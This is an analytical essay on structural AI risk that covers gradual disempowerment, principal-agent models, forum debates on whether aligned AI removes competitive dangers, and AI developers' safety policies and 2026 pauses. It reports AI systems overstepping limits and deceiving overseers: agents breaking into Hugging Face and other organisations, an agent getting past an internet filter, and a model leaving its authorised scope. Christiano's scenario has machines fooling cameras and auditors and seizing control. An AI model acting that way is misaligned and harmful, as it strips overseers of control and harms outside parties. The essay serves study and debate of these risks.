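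The labour share, the obvious number to watch, could give very late warning because it can hold steady or rise until a single invention eliminates nearly all of it. In a simple example, a product sells for 100 and requires ten tasks. Machines do nine of them at a cost of 1 each, and only people can do the tenth. If skilled people are scarce, firms may bid their wages up to 91, giving labour 91% of the price. Once a machine can do the tenth task for 1, wages fall to 1 or less.

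A fall in workers' share of income is ambiguous too. It could come from monopolies, weaker trade unions or a change in the law, and workers may be getting richer even as their share declines. It would therefore help to track what happens when people disagree with powerful institutions. If voters turn against an automation policy and the policy changes, they still have influence, however few of them have jobs. If large majorities fail to change anything in many countries, especially the most automated ones, that would be much better evidence for the argument than unemployment figures.

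These tests could also count against the theory. If several economies automated most of their work and wages fell sharply, but governments kept responding to voters and nobody lost basic necessities, the third claim would look doubtful, at least for the state. The reply that disempowerment just hadn't happened yet would also be less convincing.

### Keeping people necessary, or keeping them in charge

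Kulveit and colleagues recommend limiting AI's influence as well as measuring it. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own or decide for themselves, and tax the revenue that AI generates to support human participation. They also suggest strengthening human influence, for example with faster and more representative democratic processes, or AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent. They call for research on how to align a whole civilisation, including its institutions, not just individual AI systems.

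Some of these measures are meant to keep people necessary, and the rest are meant to keep them in charge once they no longer are. Making people necessary by law is expensive. If a rule requires a human to approve every loan, a bank has to pay someone to do it, and after years of approving nearly everything, that person may stop paying attention and be left with a salary but little influence. Better elections and faithful delegates avoid this expense, but they rely entirely on explicit control, which Kulveit and colleagues fear will not be enough by itself.

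Critch prefers a commercial remedy. He wants healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment to become rich and powerful enough to lobby for human survival, a kind of regulatory capture by humans as an interest group. He runs an AI healthcare company, so he is following his own advice and also has a financial interest in being right. The Alignment Forum reader who doubted his account of extinction asked how this would work in practice. It is a good question, because a hospital has a strong interest in keeping its patients alive only as long as they, or somebody else, can pay. If the machine economy is much larger and human incomes are falling, the healthcare lobby will be falling behind too. Critch recognises the problem and says humanity would have to coordinate globally to give these industries permanent priority.

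The other restrictions face the same difficulty. A country that limits automation on its own bears the cost and may lose ground to those that don't, as MacInnes and co-authors would predict. But the timing gives some reason for hope. In the story of the insurance company, governments could most easily have agreed on a common tax while workers still supplied 80% of public revenue, because every government then had a strong reason to listen to them.

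## Whether aligned AI would remove the structural risk, a debate from 2019 to 2026

Governments trying to agree on such a tax would have very capable AI systems to help them. If those systems were honest and loyal, they could warn each government what would happen without an agreement and help draft one. Several critics of the structural case think this would usually be enough. They argue that in stories where competition ruins everybody, it does so only because some AI system isn't doing what its owner wants. If they are right, the structural risk is part of the technical risk, and solving alignment would remove both.

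Economists already had a theory of people who don't do what they were hired to do, and the debate began there.

### What a disloyal agent costs

In economics, a principal is someone who pays another person, the agent, to act for them. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 50% if he doesn't, and he dislikes working hard as much as losing 6. If the owner could see how hard he worked, she could pay him 6 for working hard and keep 74 on average.

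But she sees only whether the project succeeds, so she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises his chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 20 to be worth the effort. He then earns 16 on average, 10 more than the work costs him. That 10 is his agency rent, and the owner keeps 64.

If the project would succeed 60% of the time even without hard work, the bonus would have to be 30. The owner would then keep only 56, so she would do better to offer no bonus and accept 60. The manager earns no rent, but the owner gets 14 less than she would if she could watch him. Economists call this kind of loss agency failure. Hiring him doesn't make her worse off in either case, because she understood the deal and could have refused it.

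Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used this theory to argue against Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which AI advisers manipulate investors and influence-seeking systems may eventually take over. He took Christiano to be predicting that rents and agency failures would grow so large that people would end up far worse off. Hanson found it more plausible that these losses grow in proportion to how much people do, so that if AI let them do twice as much, they would lose about twice as much to their agents and still be better off.

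Hanson knew of no research showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and he suspected the child would do better with more capable advisers.

Hanson also listed conditions that make agents more troublesome, and at least two could apply to AI. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide more of what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate with one another. People may understand very little of what a highly capable system is doing, and thousands of copies of one model might coordinate better than thousands of human managers. His list therefore gives some reason to expect AI agents to be more troublesome than average, though not to expect an apocalypse.

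### What the economists' models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents, and he said no. If people produce 100 a year without AI and 1,000 with it, and AI systems keep a tenth of that as rent, people have 900 a year, nine times as much as before. But the AI systems get 100 a year, as much as all of humanity used to, and they may later compete with people for resources or influence. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which he thought makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

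On this view, the main loss comes after the agents have done their jobs and collected their rents. Principal-agent models can help estimate how much the agents earn, but not what they will do with it. Carlier and Davidson thought that more complex and opaque tasks would increase the rents, while competition between easily copied AI systems would reduce them. They first wrote that agents would always get some rent, but weakened the claim after the researcher Wei Dai objected. In the example above, the manager's rent would disappear if rival managers could bid for the job by paying the owner 10 in advance.

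Carlier and Davidson found the models even less useful for the older worry about a single superintelligence that surprises its makers. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they can't show that such surprises are unlikely. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an imaginary AI system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. He replied that if its owner doesn't realise that one way of doing this would kill everyone, she may end up rewarding it for killing everyone. He said this follows so directly from the assumptions that economists may have seen little reason to study it.

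Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, which is the relevant case for advanced AI. They asked several specialists and found only two papers. Small changes in assumptions also tend to change the results of principal-agent models a great deal, so extending those results to such a different case would be risky.

Most of these models assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, first author on the 2013 race model, thought this undermined Hanson's argument, since institutions might not be able to enforce anything against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answered that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using the systems. Competition makes that doubtful, because a company whose rivals keep using AI may go bankrupt if it stops, so it may keep using a system it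 can't control.

Hanson was right that the claim of high rents needs an argument, but the research he cited is weak evidence against Christiano because it rarely deals with agents far more capable than their principals. A reader of Hanson's post described a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is some direct evidence that AI agents can have conflicts with their principals, but those models are now old, and a shopping task provides little evidence of how large the losses could become.

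The approach has remained popular. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies principal-agent economics and the law of agency to AI agents that act with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the theory to groups of AI agents, including cases where one language model delegates work to another. It cites evidence that such agents sometimes pursue goals of their own and deceive people about it.

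This approach is useful for agents that hide things or have goals of their own. But an agent that does exactly what its principal wants earns no rent and causes no agency failure, even if it does enormous harm to another agent's principal. Finding out whether competing obedient agents are dangerous requires looking at how their principals' interests conflict.

### An obedient company in the production web

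In a 2021 post, Critch described a "production web", a network of automated companies that eventually uses up what humans need to live. He was trying to show a danger beyond a single misaligned system, but many readers thought he hadn't succeeded.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, replied that the failures in the story looked like ordinary misalignment, because the management software did not serve its owners. She accepted that AI systems serving different people could get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, but she thought owners could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. She argued that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to change itself if it assigned a small probability to the others doing the same. She considered this plausible and wanted more research on it.

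Christiano asked where exactly the companies go wrong. He argued that a company whose AI serves its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to give the shareholders something they want. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. If its board members were worried, an aligned chief executive would explain the situation to them.

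He also doubted that a company would lose much of its competitive position by looking after people. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and another owner reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, her share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.) The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's hobbyists, who fell to 1% of total wealth in the earlier example only after the economy had grown by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

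The calculation assumes that property is secure. Christiano agreed that the harm is more likely to come from war between blocs that save at different rates, or from a race to grab resources in space. He therefore thought it would be more useful to discuss what treaties people would need and why they might fail to agree on them than to discuss which jobs companies automate first.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

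Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch preferred to treat it as a quantity, and warned against rounding a value just below 1 up to 1, because such a number can become very small when multiplied by itself many times. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99% of what the owners want, about 37% remains at the end.

He then described how a company might lose this quantity. Its automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects any decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will be less faithful to the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to make a deal, partly because competition law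 discourages such agreements.

Christiano thought this system was plainly misaligned. If it knows that its actions will lead to the board's death and behaves well only when somebody can check, it is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might be about how hard the check-ins are. If a few people can correct the system in two days, it was nearly aligned to begin with, and a company that skips the check-ins does so only because it is in a hurry. But if correcting the system takes as much work as training it did, the technical problem is far from solved.

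Christiano's reply succeeds against the story as Critch told it. But we can remove the misaligned system and see whether a problem is left.

### Two boards with perfectly obedient systems

Suppose companies A and B each have an automated chief executive that obeys the board perfectly and always tells it the truth. Checking in with the board slows a company down, but it also lets the board think about what it wants and change its instructions. These invented payoffs show how good each outcome is for each board, with A's listed first.

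| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops check-ins | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both boards drop their check-ins and get 2 when they could have had 3. Neither system has lied or disobeyed, so obedience alone doesn't solve the problem.

But a chief executive that is really trying to get the best result for its board wouldn't just recommend dropping the check-ins. It would look for a deal. A's system could offer to keep them as long as B keeps its own and lets A inspect the records. If B accepts and then cheats, and A notices, A drops its check-ins too and B gets 2. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. When A's chance of noticing is d, B can expect

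2d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 2d

from cheating. That is less than the 3 it gets from keeping its word if d is more than one half. The two companies therefore need only a slightly better than even chance of catching a cheat. Software may make this easier, since a company could let its rival examine the program that makes its decisions. Critch lists open-source game theory, which studies players that can read one another's code, among his own research interests.

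Someone who expects catastrophe despite aligned AI therefore has to explain why such deals would fail. They could plausibly fail because the systems that help inspectors could also help cheats, because the law may forbid the deal, or because a hundred companies are harder to bring together than two. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But none of these reasons follows from competition alone, and in this example a failed deal leaves each board only 1 worse off. For extinction to follow, boards would have to keep giving up control while honest advisers told them where it was leading.

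Critch argued that companies can easily agree on something simple, such as producing more, but that an agreement to safeguard human values is hard even to write down. The parts of each society that only want to expand might therefore cooperate with one another better than whole societies do. Christiano asked for an example. If American and Chinese makers of some product both want to expand, why would the American companies share their methods with Chinese rivals and lose business? Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it, but companies that cared about people could make that deal too, so he didn't identify an advantage that only the expansionists would have.

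### Two superpowers with honest advisers

Carl Shulman objected to the production web scenario on political grounds. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion or so, and China over $14 trillion. He argued that governments that regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons would not let a group of companies kill them. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He expected the politics to be more like avoiding nuclear war than like the slow response to climate change, because the leaders' own lives would be at stake.

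Shulman thought that aligning AI reasonably well with its individual owners would remove most of the risk. He thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. Critch saw at least a 10% chance this century of a different failure, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humans die out. Three years later, in 2024, he put 50% on a similar outcome.

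Another participant described a war that might happen even with well-meaning systems. Two governments let AI systems manage their defences because the systems have done well at other tasks. The systems sincerely believe that threatening instant retaliation is the best strategy, and they persuade their governments to adopt it. Something triggers the retaliation, and events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so much to systems that were so bad at predicting disaster.

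An intent-aligned system could still start a war through bad judgement. Shulman's optimism is therefore justified only if aligned systems are also good forecasters and leaders can tell whether a system forecasts well.

### A story that needs two failures

About a week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. In an outer alignment failure, developers train the systems for the wrong goal, even if the systems learn it correctly.

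In this story, AI runs factories, investments and armies, and people can now judge its decisions only by their results. The first disasters are small. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings, and in a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the communications from the city look normal. People fix each problem by penalising any result that later turns out to be bad, and by adding cameras, audits and inspectors.

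These fixes work for years, while the world becomes richer and harder to understand. Watchdog systems can still warn people, but people stop listening because these systems can make anything sound frightening. Finally, the machines seize the cameras and data centres and feed them good news forever. Humans are left dead or powerless, though everything is now perfect by the machines' standards.

People in the story are frightened long before the end, while they could still shut everything down, but competition discourages them from doing so. A country that shut down alone would give up any hope of defending itself, and its own systems can show it forecasts of what would happen if China didn't stop too. Christiano nevertheless classified the story as a failure of alignment, saying that every machine in it is misaligned because it aims to make things look good rather than to help people get what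 they want. An aligned watchdog would have explained the real danger and suggested what to do about it.

Rohin Shah thought Christiano's and Critch's stories were very similar, although Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano his as a failure of alignment. In Shah's view, both failures make the stories much more plausible, and neither story would be very plausible if either failure went away. For example, if each failure has a 30% chance of happening, they are independent, and a catastrophe requires both, the chance of catastrophe is 9%. Halving the chance of either failure reduces it to 4.5%, so it makes no sense to ask which failure is responsible for the 9%.

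Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment than on coordination, but thought each person's interest in the subject mattered more. Critch argued that technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how companies and countries can bargain. His argument about where to work is reasonable even if the production web does depend on misalignment.

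### Would anyone ask for advice?

The debate resumed in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues argued that methods for aligning individual AI systems would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt replied online that the problem would not be existential if each system were aligned with a particular person. He argued that people could ask their AI systems what a new way of running a company or government would lead to, and would choose something else if the systems predicted that all humans would lose power. Shareholders, board members and voters don't want to lose power, he argued, and in almost all cases they could still vote to change course.

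Greenblatt argued that some humans would keep power even if people were neither generous nor good at coordinating, because each person's selfish attempts to keep it would be enough.

Davidson (2025), in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly thought that the most convincing versions of the paper's scenario rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He argued that humans own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all national income goes to humans. If the systems earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, or governments can tax the wages. He added that AI may produce most culture, but humans with money would still decide what to buy.

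Davidson found it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose control. With aligned AI, the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the main AI companies could all learn that they were about to lose everything. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they would meet repeatedly. He guessed that humans all losing power despite solving alignment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

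Davidson also questioned the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might serve their interests much better than they could. He compared insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make important ones. Hanson had made much the same point about advisers six years earlier, using the example of a child monarch. The point about competence is fair, but people who hand decisions to an AI still need some way to remove it from power later.

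He also thought people could wait for the problem to appear, since a gradual danger leaves time to study it with the help of powerful AI. This argument is weaker if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people lose the ability to respond before they see the need to.

Davidson then tried to build the best version of the opposing argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world. Their systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who use them get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify using them, and stop wanting to hear the truth. This version still relies on imperfect alignment, and Davidson wondered whether that could last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at once, so they might soon solve the problem, or sabotage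 the work if they were badly misaligned.

### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit thought Greenblatt overestimated how much freedom powerful people have. Prime ministers and chief executives get status and money from their institutions, and in return they mostly do what helps the institution grow or survive, often while believing they are making their own choices. A leader like that might ask an AI system how to win the next election but never ask whether elections will still matter in thirty years.

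Kulveit also asked who "we" are when we ask AI for advice. Suppose a citizen's AI system tells her that humans are losing power and that only a radical reform of the government can stop it. She asks how to bring about that reform, and the system declines because its developer and the government have trained it not to help people destabilise the state. The system is honest and harmless, but not fully aligned with her. Kulveit doubted that current AI systems are aligned with their individual users at all, or that anybody is seriously aiming for this.

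If Greenblatt's "aligned" means loyal to one person, wise about politics and willing to give unwelcome advice, it is a much stronger condition than intent alignment as most developers use the term. Kulveit thought that being both "aligned with one person" and "wise" was incoherent. That seems too strong, since a good lawyer can be loyal to one client and still see what is good for other people. But he is right that solving intent alignment doesn't automatically produce such an adviser.

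### Paying for control once or for ever

Another defender of the gradual disempowerment paper offered a simple model. Groups A and B each have an AI system, and whichever group has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A tell their system to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. A should win, because its system has more options, but the people in A are no longer in control.

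Greenblatt answered that B's condition puts it at almost no disadvantage if alignment is solved. B's system can do everything A's does, and let the people in B decide later what to do with the winnings. In a race between equals, B still has nearly a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is not solved, B has to stop and work on it. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3 months, and B spends one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of one-third. Since the safety work succeeds only half the time, B's chance of winning with an aligned system falls from one-half to one-sixth.

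Much therefore depends on whether keeping control uses up B's resources once or repeatedly. Losing a tenth once leaves B with 90% of what it would otherwise have, while losing a tenth every year leaves it with about 4% after 30 years. Greenblatt expected a single loss. His opponent expected repeated losses, because it is irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence that it is aligned, and those who skip the expensive tests get ahead.

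An aligned system could also honestly tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The owner may accept, and the system will have done nothing wrong. If owners accept ten such offers in a row, the chance that the last system is aligned is about 35%. This example supports the structural case better than the production web does, because the first system is fully aligned and the danger comes from the owner's decision to compete. The eventual catastrophe would still involve a misaligned machine, but that machine would exist because of competition.

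Greenblatt and his critics also discussed what would happen to everyone else. Greenblatt said that feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output and that the share would fall as the economy grew. Another participant replied that food is a low standard, and that investors would prefer a company with ten automated workers to one that spent the same on one human and five automated workers. Greenblatt claimed only that some humans would keep control and could cheaply support the rest. He did not deny that nearly everyone could lose their jobs, and he didn't think the typical person should find his claim reassuring.

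His position is much less optimistic than "alignment solves the problem" suggests, because permanent rule by a few people could itself be an existential catastrophe.

### An AI representative for everyone

Greenblatt's main proposal was to give people their own AI representatives. Kulveit and colleagues had recommended something similar, but Kulveit argued in a later post that this would not be enough. Suppose people now hold 60% of the world's power to act, companies 20% and states 20%. If all people get loyal AI systems, companies and states will presumably get them too, and can pay for better ones.

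Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but one clever person can still sometimes outwit a large company because both rely on human brains. Kulveit expected AI to make this harder. A company's thinking is now split among many employees who misunderstand one another, so it may gain more than a person would from moving that thinking to computers. Its AI systems could also share a single plan, which the separate systems of a million citizens would not.

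One reader argued that representatives might coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not be the only ones to benefit. Another worried that the richest people might use capital-intensive strategies that leave over 99% of humanity with almost no influence. A third had proposed a government-run system in which every citizen gets an equally powerful representative, and the representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. This would deal with the inequality, but only if the government wanted citizens to have that much power and could stop rich people from using better systems elsewhere.

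Kulveit similarly thought that representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. Nobody has good evidence on how unequal AI negotiators would divide things between their owners. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

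### What "aligned" has to mean

Whether aligned AI removes the structural risk depends on what the word includes.

| What an aligned system does | What this would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies its owner whenever the owner checks | Open disobedience | Owners check less and less, as in the production web |
| Follows the mission of an institution | Software that works against the institution | The institution itself stops serving people |
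| Tries to do what its owner wants and is honest with the owner | The production web as Critch told it, and Christiano's 2021 story | Owners gamble, fight each other or shut everyone else out |
| Does all this, forecasts and bargains well, and has an owner who listens | Most races and wars that nobody wants, if the owners can verify their deals | A few owners rule the rest |
| Serves humanity as a whole | Nearly everything, almost by definition | Companies may have little reason to build it |

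Critch has the stronger argument in the first row. Greenblatt accepts the problem in the second row, writing that people would be in trouble if every AI system served only an organisation's mission. In the third row, Christiano's objection succeeds against the production web, but the owner who accepts a 90% gamble is still a danger. The fourth row is close to what Shulman, Greenblatt and Davidson have in mind, and it includes political conditions that no alignment method can guarantee.

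The last row requires a different kind of goal. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system is aligned with its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also takes account of the system's effects on others. Customers have much less reason to pay for social alignment, so regulators might have to require it.

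## What AI developers did under competition, 2018 to 2026

Companies can also take precautions that nobody requires. A few companies have been competing for years to build the most capable AI systems and have published many of their safety promises, so their conduct is a partial test of the structural case.

Supporters of the structural case would expect companies to cut safety as rivals catch up, and would expect none to slow down alone. They would also expect companies to make their promises depend on what rivals do and to ask for rules that bind everyone. Critics would expect companies that see a serious danger to hold back, even at some loss to themselves, and to make deals with one another. Both sides would expect a company to pause after its own system had done damage.

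The 2013 race model is more precise. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's precautions in the model depend on the size of its lead. A pause by the leader therefore counts against the model only if it lasts long enough to put that lead at risk.

### Promises about rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

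OpenAI itself would presumably decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it isn't known to have ever made that decision. OpenAI later repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Euronews (2026) reported that the company left it out of a new set of principles in April 2026. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

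By 2025 OpenAI was also planning for a careless rival. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models that could contribute to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is stricter than that sounds. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had done this. It could then lower its own safeguards only if

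- this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledged the change, and
- its safeguards stayed more protective than the rival's, and it shared information to prove it.

The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop one. If five companies have safeguards rated 8 on some scale and a sixth releases a system with safeguards rated 2, all five could drop to 3 and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk protects better, but less so when each company judges only its own effect. Once criminals can use one unguarded model, a second may not help them much more, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds little risk.

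Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but a right to lower safeguards is not evidence that OpenAI lowered any. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This comes closer to such evidence, but it is ambiguous because OpenAI was automating more of its tests, and the shorter reviews may have been just as thorough.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others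 carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with narrower ones. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

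| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
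| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy leaves out the case in the last row, the one that worries structural pessimists most. The second promise is also easy to escape, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of showing that it is careful, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

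This is the best evidence for the structural prediction, since a company gave up a safety commitment and cited its rivals as the reason. But Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast. It also rewrote parts of the policy for other reasons, such as finding its lists of required controls too rigid. And a company that finds a promise inconvenient may prefer to blame its competitors. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

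A company could consistently hold both OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the policies of 2025 and 2026, because the Charter is about a careful rival that is ahead and the later policies are mostly about careless ones. But keeping the Charter's promise could have meant losing the race, whereas the newer clauses let a company relax its precautions, or carry on without a pause, when caution would leave it behind.

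### The pauses of 2026

If no company ever slowed down alone, the following events should not have happened.

- After a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
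- Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- After an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India, though the Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government sites.
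- OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September.

These interruptions are weak evidence about how companies behave under competition. A company without rivals would also want to stop after its agents had attacked outsiders, if only to avoid lawsuits. The two companies' summer pauses also came at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

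Anthropic's next delay is more informative because no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

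*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point. If Anthropic were equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its closest rival to three months ahead, losing six weeks would cut its chance of being ahead from 50% to 25%.

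But Anthropic may have known that it was ahead. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. With a lead of three months, it could wait six weeks and still be first. The race model predicts this behaviour, and Anthropic promises something similar in its policy. The delay therefore refutes the claim that nobody slows down alone, but it is consistent with the claim that companies are only as careful as their lead allows.

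Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a document for investors on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public in November, and it kept releasing new versions of its products. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Part of the delay also served the company's commercial interests, because better security makes it harder for rivals to steal its models.

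Older cases involved larger sacrifices. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. Tech Trenches also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back a later model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If these accounts are accurate, a company can sacrifice a good deal on its own. But Amodei was describing his own company, and neither delay ended the race.

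### Calls to slow down together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

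The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. The 1,171 signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Employees are well placed to notice such pressure, though those who felt it most were probably also the most likely to sign.

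On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which Outlook India summarises in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, independent evaluators would get the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits. Third, governments would try to include authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

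*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that approach, the companies would still be racing in private. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

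Agreement among companies also faces a legal obstacle. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the production web debate, Critch made a similar point about competition law. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

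Neither government welcomed the plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

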